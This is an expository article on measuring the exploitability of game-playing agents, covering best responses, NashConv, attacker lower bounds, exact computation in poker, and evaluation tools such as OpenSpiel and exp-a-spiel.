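# Measuring how exploitable trained agents are: best responses and attack budgets

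## What exploitability is and how it is scored

In game theory, exploitability measures how badly a fixed way of playing a game can lose. It compares the result against the most damaging opponent the rules allow with the result perfect play would guarantee. Computer poker researchers made it a standard test of their programs, and it is now common in reinforcement learning, where agents learn to play by trial and error. For example, *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) computed it exactly in five large games to compare learning algorithms over more than 7,000 training runs.

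Tournament results cannot replace a measure of exploitability, because an agent may beat every opponent it meets and still have a weakness that none of them exploited.

### Game trees, information sets and two kinds of poker

Game theorists represent a game played in sequence as a tree. Each branch is a player's action or a chance event, such as a card deal or dice roll, and each node is a history, the sequence of all actions and chance events so far. Every path ends in a payoff for each player. A two-player game is zero-sum if the payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

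Poker players, unlike chess and Go players, do not see the whole history of the game, which limits what they can act on. An information set contains all the game states that look the same to the player who must act. For example, if player 1 cannot see player 2's cards, all the deals that differ only in those cards belong to one information set. A policy (called a "strategy" in many papers) gives the probability of each action at every information set. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues) also distinguishes a player, who occupies one seat, from an agent, which needs a policy for every seat because poker programs swap positions after each hand.

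Much of the evidence on exploitability comes from heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em. One player puts a big blind into the pot, the other puts in a small blind of half that size, and each receives two private cards. There are four rounds of betting. The first takes place before any public cards are dealt, the second after three are dealt, the third after a fourth, and the last after a fifth. At each turn a player may fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's chips, or raise. If nobody folds, the pot goes to the player with the better five-card hand, chosen from their two private cards and the five public ones.

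Limit hold'em fixes the size of every bet and allows at most four bets per round, so a player never has more than three actions to choose from. No-limit hold'em allows a bet of any whole number of chips, from a minimum up to everything the player has left. In 2010, the Annual Computer Poker Competition, a tournament for poker programs, adopted a no-limit version in which both players start each hand with 20,000 chips and the big blind is 100.

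That change in the betting rules makes the game vastly larger. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ information sets, or decision points, in the limit game and $6.4 \times 10^{161}$ in the competition's no-limit game. Merging hands that differ only by an exchange of suits, and so are strategically identical, reduces the counts to $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ and $2.8 \times 10^{160}$. The round figures in common use, $10^{14}$ for limit and $10^{160}$ for no-limit, mix an unmerged count with a merged one, but the discrepancy is tiny compared with the gap between the two games. Johanson estimated that the standard solving algorithm of the time would need 523 terabytes of memory for the limit game and about $10^{138}$ yottabytes for the no-limit one (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes). Researchers can compute exact exploitability in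 limit hold'em but only bounds on it in full no-limit hold'em.

### From best response to exploitability

Let $u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be player 1's average payoff when player 1 follows policy $\pi_1$ and player 2 follows $\pi_2$. A best response to $\pi_2$ is a policy for player 1 that earns the highest average payoff against it. Player 2's policy stays fixed, so finding a best response is a one-player optimisation problem. In small games, a program can solve it by working backwards through the game tree.

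A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, from which no single player gains by changing only their own. In two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium policy also carries a guarantee, which rests on the minimax theorem. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) gives the theorem in this form:

$$v_1 = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1,\pi_2).$$

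The game value for player 1, $v_1$, is the highest average payoff that player 1 can guarantee whatever player 2 does. It is also the lowest average payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. Player 2's value is $v_2 = -v_1$. An equilibrium policy for either player earns at least that player's value, on average, against every opponent.

Exploitability is the shortfall from that guarantee. For a policy in player 1's seat,

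$$\varepsilon_1(\pi_1) = v_1 - \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2),$$

which is zero if the policy is optimal and positive otherwise. The game value has to be in the formula because some seats are worse than others. A player who loses only as much as perfect play would lose from the same seat has given nothing away.

In a game as large as hold'em the value of a seat may be unknown. Johanson and colleagues get round this by letting the agent play both seats. The two game values then cancel, and the agent's exploitability is simply the average of what best responses win from it:

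$$\varepsilon(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\pi_1,\pi_2') + \max_{\pi_1'} u_1(\pi_1',\pi_2)\Big].$$

NashConv approaches the same thing from the definition of equilibrium. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while everyone else stays put:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \Big[\max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\Big],$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all players except $i$. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, scored learned poker policies with this formula and read the result as a distance from equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game the terms $u_1(\pi)$ and $u_2(\pi)$ add up to zero and drop out. What remains is the sum of the two best-response values, exactly twice $\varepsilon(\pi)$. The formula for NashConv still makes sense with three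 or more players, but the guarantee behind exploitability is then gone.

### A lopsided rock-paper-scissors player

In rock-paper-scissors, a win can be scored as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time, and the game value is 0.

A player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25% loses the most to an opponent who always plays paper. That opponent beats the rock, draws with the paper and loses to the scissors, for an average of $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ per round. Constant rock earns $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ against the same player, and constant scissors earns $0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25$. A mixture of moves earns a weighted average of these three numbers, so no policy does better than constant paper, and the player's exploitability is 0.25 per round. Against a uniform opponent, who plays each move a third of the time,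 the same player breaks even, as does every policy.

If the lopsided player occupies both seats, each side could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.5 and the average is 0.25. If it plays against the uniform player, only the uniform player can gain by switching, so NashConv is 0.25 and the average is 0.125. Because this average covers both players, it understates the lopsided player's weakness, which still lets an opponent gain 0.25. In general, an averaged exploitability of $\varepsilon$ guarantees only that neither player can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by deviating (*Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization*, 2026).

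### Why match results and ratings miss the worst case

Suppose the lopsided player enters a tournament with the uniform player and a player who always chooses rock. Every pairing is even on average, including the lopsided player against the one who always chooses rock. Given enough of these results, a rating system would rate all three equally. Then a fourth player joins who always chooses scissors.

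| Player | Average payoff against the other two original entrants | Payoff against constant scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | 0 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Constant rock | 0 | +1 | 1 |

Adding the newcomer breaks the tie but puts the players in the wrong order. Constant rock now ranks first, even though it loses every round to constant paper, and the one player nobody can exploit ranks last of the original three.

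Elo ratings, the usual way to summarise such results, give each player one number and predict the outcome of a match from the difference between two players' numbers. They are known to handle cycles poorly, such as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives an example with three agents in which Elo rates two equally, although one wins most of its games against both of the others and the second beats only one opponent. The problem can also occur without an obvious cycle. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) finds traces of it in the detailed win probabilities of players who mix only rock and scissors.

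A better rating formula would fix that defect but not the larger one. In the three-player tournament, every head-to-head result is zero, so no formula can infer from the results that constant paper would beat two of the entrants. That information is missing because no entrant played paper. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) make the related complaint that poker tournament results are relative to the field and can depend heavily on small details of the tournament's design, such as a cap on winnings.

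Even between serious poker programs, the winner of a match can be more exploitable than the loser. Poker researchers count winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h, or mb/g), and a professional's rule of thumb is that a strong player should aim to win at least 50. In Johanson and colleagues' measurements of programs from the 2010 poker competition, the top-ranked Rockhopper beat Hyperborean by 3 mbb/h, with a margin of error of 2. A best response would have won 300 mbb/h from Rockhopper and 135 from Hyperborean.

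### What an attack proves, and what a failed one does not

Exact calculation is often out of the question, but one half of the problem has an easy solution. Let $\tau$ be any legal policy for an attacker in player 2's seat. A best response does at least as well as $\tau$ by definition, so

$$u_2(\pi_1, \tau) - v_2 \;\le\; \max_{\pi_2'} u_2(\pi_1, \pi_2') - v_2 \;=\; \varepsilon_1(\pi_1).$$

The attacker's expected winnings minus the game value are a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Lisý and Bowling used this bound to test no-limit programs. *Approximate Exploitability*, by Timbers, Bard and colleagues, applies it to attackers learned by a neural network and points out that the bound equals the true exploitability only when the attacker is an exact best response. The bound holds however the attacker was produced and however well it plays in general. Always playing paper is a terrible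 policy, but it still shows that the lopsided player is exploitable for at least 0.25.

The attacker must be legal in a strict sense. It may know the victim's full policy, since a best response is defined against that policy. It must not see the victim's private cards or know in advance which action a random draw will select. No policy within the rules could use such knowledge, so the inequality would fail if the attacker had it. The bound also applies to expected winnings, which a finite run of games only estimates. A lucky attacker can win more than its expected amount, so a reported bound needs a confidence interval.

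A failed attack may reveal nothing about how exploitable an agent is. An attacker who always plays scissors against the lopsided player loses 0.25 per round. This gives a lower bound of −0.25, which is useless because exploitability is never negative. Lisý and Bowling give a more extreme example from poker, in which a player always calls and each side has 200 big blinds. The best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then bet everything whenever the chance of winning exceeds one half. It makes this bet on half of the hands and wins three quarters of the bets, for an average profit of a quarter of the stack, or about 50 big blinds per hand. An attacker who may only fold or call wins nothing from the same player.

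An attack can fail because the victim is hard to exploit or because the attacker is weak. The failure is some evidence that the victim is hard to exploit if there is a separate reason to trust the attacker, such as the same method recovering nearly all of the exploitability of policies whose exact score is known. Even then, it does not establish an upper bound on the victim's exploitability.

Studies often report exact exploitability scores and estimates from trained attackers under the same heading. *NashPG* (2025), a paper on a learning algorithm for finding equilibria, reports exact scores for Kuhn and Leduc poker, two miniature versions of the game. For larger games, it instead reports the winnings of an attacker trained from scratch against the frozen policy. A lower exact score means the policy is less exploitable, but a lower score in the larger games may mean only that one attacker's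 training went badly.

### Sum, average or one player's loss

Readers who compare scores across papers can also be off by a factor of two. A player who always folds illustrates this. The player loses half a big blind (500 mbb) per hand from the small blind and 1,000 mbb from the big blind. Finding these losses doesn't require calculating a best response, because the opponent only has to stay in the hand.

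| Quantity | Score of always folding (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| NashConv, the sum over both seats | 1,500 |
| Exploitability averaged over both seats | 750 |
| Exploitability from the small blind alone | 500 + value of that seat |
| Exploitability from the big blind alone | 1,000 + value of that seat |

The values of the two seats cancel, which is why the single-seat scores also add up to 1,500.

All of these conventions are in use, and a score's name does not settle which one applies. *RSD-Poker* (2026) states that its exploitability is NashConv divided by two, and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) also takes the average. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines exploitability as the sum of the two best-response values, without halving it. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (2026)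 treats "exploitability" and "NashConv" as two names for one quantity. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) measures how much more than the equilibrium value an opponent can obtain against a single policy. The software used in that paper reports NashConv, so the paper halves it.

Timbers and colleagues define exploitability as the average but list NashConv for simple limit hold'em policies, with 1,500 for always folding and 2,330 for always calling. Johanson and colleagues give 750 and 1,163, which are the same measurements halved, apart from rounding. When a poker paper doesn't make its convention clear, the quickest way to identify it is to check the figure for always folding.

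### The all-or-nothing problem in Go

Exploitability can grade policies finely in poker, where a small mistake usually loses a few chips, but not in Go. Go is a deterministic game of perfect information, and under rules that exclude draws, each game ends in a win (1) or a loss (−1). If both players play perfectly, the same color always wins.

If a program always makes the same move in the same position, an attacker who knows one sequence of moves that beats it can replay that sequence and win every game. In the favoured seat, such a program therefore either never loses to anyone or always loses to its best response. If a winning line exists against it in each seat, best responses earn 1 from both, and its averaged exploitability is 1, the same score as a program that resigns on its first move. With some randomness in the program's moves, the score can fall slightly below 1, since the attacker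 can no longer count on a particular reply, but a weakness that the attacker can reach by many routes will still produce a score close to the maximum. Go has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points, by the estimate that Timbers and colleagues cite, so we should expect some winning line to exist against any practical program.

KataGo, a superhuman Go program, had one such weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that won more than 97% of their games against it. The attackers win by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and human experts could learn the method and use it without a computer. A win rate of 97% gives an average payoff of 0.94, while an opponent of a program that resigns at once gets 1. The two programs are therefore almost equally exploitable, although almost any other opponent could tell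 them apart within a few moves.

This difficulty also arises to some extent in poker. In Leduc poker, a policy that always folds has an exploitability of 1, while a rough approximation of an equilibrium, produced by seven iterations of a solving algorithm, has an exploitability of 1.01. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against each policy and found the approximation much harder to exploit, but the final scores don't reflect this difference.

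The Go experiments by Timbers and colleagues can be read the same way. They compared two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself, which differed in how they learned to evaluate positions. One version won only 23% of its games against the other, but a trained attacker beat it in roughly 20% of games and beat the other in 40%, so they call it the less exploitable of the two. However, these win rates are lower bounds on exploitability, and a more gradual training schedule for the attacker raised them to around 90%. If both programs have a true exploitability near the maximum, as the all-or-nothing argument suggests, then the gap between 20% and 40% reflects how hard it was to find a winning line with a given amount of training. For strong programs in games like Go, this difficulty is more informative than exploitability itself, and it has to be stated in terms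 of the resources the attacker used, such as training compute.

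## How an exact best response is computed

Because the victim's policy is fixed, a program that works backwards through the game tree can treat the victim's moves as chance events with known probabilities. But when cards are private, the attacker must choose a single action for all the histories in an information set.

### The recursion

The reach probability $r(h)$ of a history $h$ is the product of the probabilities of every chance event and victim action leading to $h$. It leaves out the attacker's actions, which have not been computed yet.

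The program walks down the tree and carries the reach probabilities with it. At each end state it multiplies the attacker's payoff by the reach probability. On the way back up, it adds the values of the branches at chance events and victim decisions. No further weighting is necessary there, because $r$ already contains those probabilities. At an attacker's decision it totals the value of each action over all the histories in the information set, and keeps the largest total. In symbols, the value of an attacker's information set $I$ is

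$$V(I) = \max_{a}\Big[\sum_{z\in Z(I,a)} r(z)\,u(z) \;+ \sum_{I'\in C(I,a)} V(I')\Big],$$

where $u(z)$ is the attacker's payoff at end state $z$, $Z(I,a)$ contains the end states that can follow action $a$ without another attacker decision, and $C(I,a)$ contains the information sets at which the attacker may act next. The program never divides by the probability of being in $I$, since dividing every action's total by the same number would not change which one is largest. The actions that win these comparisons make up the best response, and the value at the root is what it earns.

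### A worked example in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker uses three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card. Player 1 may check or bet one chip. After a bet, player 2 folds or calls. After a check, player 2 may also check or bet. A second check leads to a showdown for one chip, while a bet lets player 1 fold or call. A called bet leads to a showdown for two chips.

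Suppose the victim is player 2 and plays as follows.

| Victim's card | Probability of betting after a check | Probability of calling a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | ½ | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | 0 |
| King | 1 | 1 |

Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6. The next table leaves that common factor out until the end.

| Attacker's card | Bet at once | Check, victim checks | Check, victim bets, fold | Check, victim bets, call | Best choice |
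|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 1 − 2 = −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | Bet: −1 |
| Queen | 1 − 2 = −1 | ½ | −1½ | 1 − 2 = −1 | Check, then call: ½ − 1 = −½ |
| King | 1 + 1 = 2 | ½ + 1 = 1½ | −½ | 1 | Check, then call: 1½ + 1 = 2½ |

The most important step is in the queen's row, when the attacker has checked and the victim has bet. The victim then holds a jack with reach probability ½ or a king with reach probability 1. Folding loses one chip in either case, for a total of −1½. Calling wins two chips against a jack and loses two against a king, for a total of $½ \times 2 - 1 \times 2 = -1$. Calling is therefore better, even though the victim is twice as likely to hold the king. The program then adds the ½ earned when the victim checks a jack, so checking is worth −½, which is better than betting.

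The values of the three best choices add up to 1, and restoring the factor of 1/6 gives the best response an average profit of 1/6 of a chip per hand. With perfect play on both sides, player 1 loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, so the victim's exploitability as player 2 is $1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9$ of a chip. For an agent that plays both seats, a second pass would put the attacker in the other seat, and the two results would be averaged.

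A program that took the maximum separately for each history would overstate the attacker's profit, because it would choose actions as if the attacker could see the victim's card, which the rules forbid. For example, it would call with the queen against the jack but fold the queen against the king. Over all six deals, it would compute an average profit of ½ chip per hand, three times the correct figure.

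### Why limit hold'em seemed out of reach

The recursion visits each game state only once, so it takes much less computation than the many passes an equilibrium solver makes. But two-player limit hold'em has $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ game states, and visiting each one once would take about ten years at three billion states a second. Until 2011, poker researchers could run exact calculations only on toy games, and they judged programs for the full-size game by tournament results.

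Johanson and colleagues removed this obstacle with four changes, none of which makes the answer less exact.

The victim cannot see the attacker's card, so the victim's reach probabilities are the same whichever card the attacker holds. A conventional tree walk still recomputes them for each card. The faster program avoids this by walking a tree of public states, each of which groups the histories that look the same to a spectator who sees no private cards. All histories in an information set must belong to the same public state, and the public states must form a tree.

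In the Kuhn example, one public state covers every deal in which the attacker has checked and the victim has bet. The program reaches this state with the vector (½, 0, 1), which holds the victim's reach probabilities for jack, queen and king. It uses the same vector for all three attacker cards, each time leaving out the entry for the card the attacker holds, and returns the values (−1, −1, 1), one for each attacker card. It does the same additions and comparisons as the ordinary recursion, but in a different order.

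In hold'em, a player can hold any of 1,326 two-card hands, so one query to the victim's policy can replace as many as 1,326. This saves the most time when queries are slow, as they are for a policy that takes up many gigabytes on disk. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

**Valuing end states in linear time.** Once all five public cards are out, each player may hold any of 1,081 hands, so comparing every attacker hand with every victim hand takes more than a million comparisons at each showdown. The result depends only on which hand ranks higher, so the program can instead sort the hands by strength and go through the list once. For each attacker hand, it needs the total reach probability of the weaker victim hands and of the stronger ones, and it updates these two totals as it moves up the list.

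The totals include some impossible hands, since the two players cannot hold the same card. If the attacker holds cards $a$ and $b$, the corrected total for any group of victim hands is

$$R - R_a - R_b + R_{ab}.$$

Here $R$ is the group's total reach probability, $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the parts from hands containing each card, and $R_{ab}$ is the part from the hand containing both. The last term is added back because the two subtractions removed that hand twice. Sorting takes a little more than linear time, but the program sorts once for each complete set of public cards and reuses the order at every end state that follows. In hold'em the whole procedure ran 7.7 times faster than comparing all pairs. Similar shortcuts exist outside poker, for example in games where each player's private information contributes separately and additively to the payoff.

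**Merging equivalent suits.** When deals differ only by an exchange of suits, the program evaluates one of them and multiplies its value by the number of equivalent deals as it passes values back up the tree. This makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. The result is exact only if the victim also plays equivalent deals identically. A neural network that treats hearts and spades slightly differently would not meet this condition unless its designers converted every deal to a standard form before passing it to the network.

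**Solving subgames in parallel.** Branches of the public tree share no work below the point where they split, so they can be solved in parallel. Johanson and colleagues cut the tree at the start of the second betting round. Seven betting sequences lead there, each with 1,755 possible sets of three public cards, counting sets that differ only in how the suits are labelled as one. That makes 12,285 subgames for each seat and 24,570 in total. Each subgame took about four and a half minutes on average. The full calculation took 76 CPU-days, or just over a day on 72 processors, plus less than a minute to combine the results at the top of the tree.

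The paper describes these gains as orthogonal. If the first three multiply, they reduce the work by a factor of about 18,000, to the equivalent of $5 \times 10^{13}$ state visits. Over 76 CPU-days, that is roughly eight million visits a second. The ten-year estimate was based on a rate about 400 times higher.

The results are exact except for floating-point rounding. For a policy that always raises, an independent calculation posted on a poker forum in 2007 gave the same figure once the units matched. Johanson and colleagues then scored more than three dozen policies, which took ten CPU-years.

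### What the method requires

The recursion requires the victim's action probabilities at every information set the attacker can force play to reach. Match records are not enough, because a best response may steer play into situations that no earlier opponent reached. The victim's policy must also stay fixed throughout the calculation.

The attacker needs perfect recall. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart et al., 2019), the paper that introduced a widely used software library for research on games, defines this to mean that all histories in one information set contain the same sequence of the player's own earlier information sets and actions. Without perfect recall, an attacker could reach the same information set through different choices of its own. The best action there would depend on which choice it had made earlier, which a program working backwards from the end has not yet determined.

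The victim does not need perfect recall, because the recursion requires only the victim's action probabilities at every information set of the real game. Several of the poker programs that Johanson and colleagues scored came from abstractions that discard earlier details of the hand, but these programs still assign those probabilities.

Finally, the tree must be small enough for a computer to enumerate. The accelerated method uses the public tree instead of the game tree, which helps greatly in poker because the betting is public and only the cards are hidden. It still can't handle full no-limit hold'em, which has far too many betting sequences alone.

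### Agents that search or adapt during play

Many strong game programs compute a policy for each situation when they reach it, rather than storing a complete policy. The obvious way to measure how exploitable such an agent is is to query it at every information set, record its outputs in a table, and compute a best response to the table. Researchers call this tabularization.

Even where the result is valid, computing it can take too long to be practical. At one second per search, filling in the table would take 69 days for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, a small game with six million information sets. For limit hold'em, it would take more than 400,000 years, even after merging suits. A search that makes random choices also needs repeated runs at each information set to estimate its action probabilities.

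If an agent remembers earlier matches, the table may not describe how it plays. *Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small game called Coordinated Matching Pennies. Player 1 secretly chooses heads or tails. A public coin flip then determines whether player 2 chooses in situation $s_1$ or $s_2$. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and otherwise player 2 wins. Player 2 is unexploitable whenever its probabilities of choosing heads in the two situations average one half.

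Their example agent, PlayCache, plays as player 2. It chooses heads in whichever of $s_1$ and $s_2$ it meets first and tails in the other, then repeats those choices from then on. A researcher who queries it at $s_1$ and then at $s_2$ records heads at $s_1$ and tails at $s_2$, while querying in the opposite order gives the reverse. Both recorded policies have zero exploitability. Yet PlayCache always chooses heads in its first match, so an opponent who chooses heads is certain to win that match. No fixed policy reproduces this behaviour, and computing an exact best response to either recorded policy does not reveal the weakness.

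When the agent remembers nothing, separate searches can also combine into a policy that can be exploited. In the same game, "always heads in $s_1$, always tails in $s_2$" and "heads half the time in both" are both equilibrium policies for player 2. If the agent's search finds the first policy in $s_1$ and the second in $s_2$, the agent will play heads three quarters of the time overall. An opponent who always chooses heads then earns 0.5 per match.

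Šustr and colleagues reproduced this failure with Online Outcome Sampling, a search algorithm that concentrates on the situation the agent is in. They set up the searches in $s_1$ and $s_2$ to make them likely to settle on different equilibria. Each search produced a policy for the whole game with an exploitability of about 0.001, but the table assembled from the actions the agent would use in play had an exploitability of 0.17, even after a million iterations. Low exploitability in one search's policy is therefore no evidence that the whole agent is hard to exploit.

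Šustr and colleagues propose measuring soundness instead of exploitability. An agent is $\varepsilon$-sound if, against any opponent and over any number of matches, its expected average payoff is at least what a fixed $\varepsilon$-equilibrium policy would earn. To calculate this exactly, a program treats a series of matches as one long game, in which the agent's actions become chance events whose probabilities depend on everything that has happened so far. The ordinary recursion works on this game, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of matches. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), a thesis that develops the same framework, calls soundness the proper worst-case measure but notes that it can be hard to compute.

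The problem does not arise for an agent whose play always follows one predetermined policy, even if it computes that policy piece by piece. Šustr and colleagues put DeepStack and Libratus, two no-limit poker programs, in this class because each new search stays consistent with the same approximate equilibrium. Tabularization would in principle give the right answer for them, but no-limit hold'em is too large for it.

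### OpenSpiel and exp-a-spiel

For small games, researchers can use existing code instead of writing the recursion themselves. DeepMind's OpenSpiel includes a Python routine, *best_response.py* (2019), that follows the recursion closely. It lists every history at which the attacker acts, together with its reach probability, and groups the histories by information set. It sets the probability of the attacker's own actions to 1 so that they don't affect the reach probabilities. At each information set, it then selects the action with the highest reach-weighted value. An optional setting saves time by skipping branches below a chosen probability, but the result is exact only if that threshold stays at its default of zero. OpenSpiel also has a faster C++ version that Python programs can call.

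The Python routine keeps all histories and their computed values in memory, so its memory use grows with the number of histories, which can be thousands of times the number of information sets. Rudolph and colleagues wrote a separate library, exp-a-spiel, to avoid this growth. It represents each player's policy as a vector with one entry for every action at every information set. Each entry is the product of that player's own action probabilities from the start of the game through that action. If $x$ and $y$ are the two players' vectors, player 1's average payoff is $x^{\top}Ay$, where the matrix $A$ combines the payoffs with the chance probabilities.

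Multiplying $A$ by $y$ weights every payoff by the victim's reach probabilities and adds up the results for each of player 1's action sequences. A single pass from the last decisions to the first then picks the best action at each information set. These are the same steps as in the Kuhn example, in matrix form. The library repeats them for player 2 and adds the two best-response values; the paper defines exploitability as half that sum.

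This sequence-form representation is roughly 1,000 times more compact than the game trees, but $A$ is still too large to store, so the library generates its entries as needed. In games on a 3×3 board, it divides the work among processor threads according to the 81 possible pairs of opening moves. For Liar's Dice, in which players roll dice in private and bid publicly on the total shown, it uses a shortcut much like Johanson and colleagues' public tree. A public tree would help far less in the board games, because moves are hidden and little information is public.

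In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, neither player sees the other's marks, and a player learns that a square is taken only by trying to use it. Dark Hex hides the opponent's stones in the same way in Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of a board. After a failed move, the classical rules let the player choose again, while the "abrupt" rules end the turn. Rudolph and colleagues timed both libraries on a 24-core machine with 256 gigabytes of memory.

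| Game | Game states | Information sets | OpenSpiel | exp-a-spiel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice, one six-sided die each | 294,883 | 24,576 | 5 s | 0.04 s |
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | out of memory | 11 s |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | out of memory | 27 s |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | out of memory | 27 s |
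| 3×3 Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | out of memory | 47 s |
| 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | out of memory | 47 s |

All of these games are far smaller than limit hold'em, which Johanson and colleagues had scored 14 years earlier. The advance is in computing time and access. A calculation that takes 76 CPU-days is practical for a few dozen finished programs, but not for comparing thousands of training runs. At 47 seconds per policy, one machine could score 7,000 policies in less than four days. Most earlier papers on deep reinforcement learning in such games had reported exact scores only for much smaller ones, typically Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets.

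What an exact exploitability score means depends on the game. In 3×3 Dark Hex under the classical rules, the first player can force a win, so the second player loses every game against perfect play. No second-player policy can do worse than that, so all of them have an exploitability of zero, and any difference between agents' scores comes from how they play as the first player.

Rudolph and colleagues confirmed the first player's winning policy by computing its exact result against an opponent who chooses moves uniformly at random. The policy wins every time. Because a random opponent has some chance of playing any legal sequence of moves, the policy must also beat every other opponent, so they did not need a separate best response calculation.

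This procedure is easy to apply to trained neural networks that act without searching. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) query their network at every information set and then run OpenSpiel's routine, or exp-a-spiel for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Board size remains a hard limit on exact computation. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex because it is the largest version for which computing exact exploitability was feasible. The number of information sets rises from 94 on the 2×2 board to 27 million on the 3×3 board. For 4×4 and 5×5 Dark Hex, the earlier papers that Rudolph and colleagues surveyed give only approximate exploitability or head-to-head results.

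## What exact scores showed about poker programs and neural policies

Exact best responses became practical for limit hold'em in 2011. Johanson and colleagues used them in the full-size game to find out how exploitable the leading programs were, whether the programs were improving from year to year, and whether solving a more detailed simplification of the game produced a policy that was harder to exploit.

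### The 2010 competition entries

For scale, always folding loses 750 mbb/h to a best response, always raising loses 3,698, and an even mix of calling and raising loses 2,407.

Johanson and colleagues then scored seven programs from the 2010 competition with the cooperation of the programs' developers. The table also gives each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entry, with a 95% confidence interval.

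| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Four of the six opponents lost to Rockhopper by less than 10 mbb/h, but their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/h. Rockhopper's expected winnings against each opponent are a lower bound on that opponent's exploitability, but a very loose one. For PULPO, the bound is about 9 mbb/h, roughly 2% of its exploitability. Even Littlerock, which lost 77 mbb/h, would have lost more than five times as much to a best response.

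PULPO never randomises, and its designers gave up protection against the worst case to get better results against weak opponents. With this approach, PULPO won the competition's bankroll event, which ranked programs by their total winnings against the field, even though its exploitability was 399.

A best response is computed from the victim's complete policy, which no human or program in the competition knew. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent without that knowledge could win 135 mbb/h from Hyperborean, more than two and a half times the rate a strong professional aims for. An exact score is only an upper limit on what such an opponent would win.

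### Larger abstractions and longer training

Most of the leading programs were built the same way. Limit hold'em was too large to solve, so developers solved an abstraction, a smaller game that merges situations they considered similar, and used the resulting policy in the real game. A typical abstraction sorts hands into "buckets" by strength, and the policy treats every hand in a bucket alike. More buckets make the abstraction larger and more detailed.

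An equilibrium of the abstract game is unexploitable only against opponents who must use the same buckets. Real opponents can use every detail of their hand, so a finer abstraction does not necessarily produce a less exploitable policy. In 2009, Kevin Waugh and others found examples of this in a toy poker game. When they split existing buckets without merging any, the new solutions were sometimes much more exploitable.

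Johanson and colleagues looked for the same effect in limit hold'em and did not find it. The University of Alberta's entries in competitions and matches against humans between 2007 and 2010 used larger and larger abstractions, and their exploitability fell consistently. Those entries also changed in other ways, so the researchers then varied only the abstraction's size. They tested four methods of building abstractions and included two cases in which the larger abstraction strictly refined a smaller one. Exploitability fell each time, with diminishing returns. The finding from a toy game did not carry over to the full game here, which is reassuring about the abstractions that poker developers actually used, but no theorem rules out exceptions.

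Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a popular solver among the competitors, keeps a policy for each player and plays the two against each other over many iterations. At each information set, it keeps a running total of each action's regret, which is how much more that action would have earned than the policy's own choices. It then shifts probability towards the actions with the most regret. The average of the policies from all iterations approaches an equilibrium of the game that CFR is solving.

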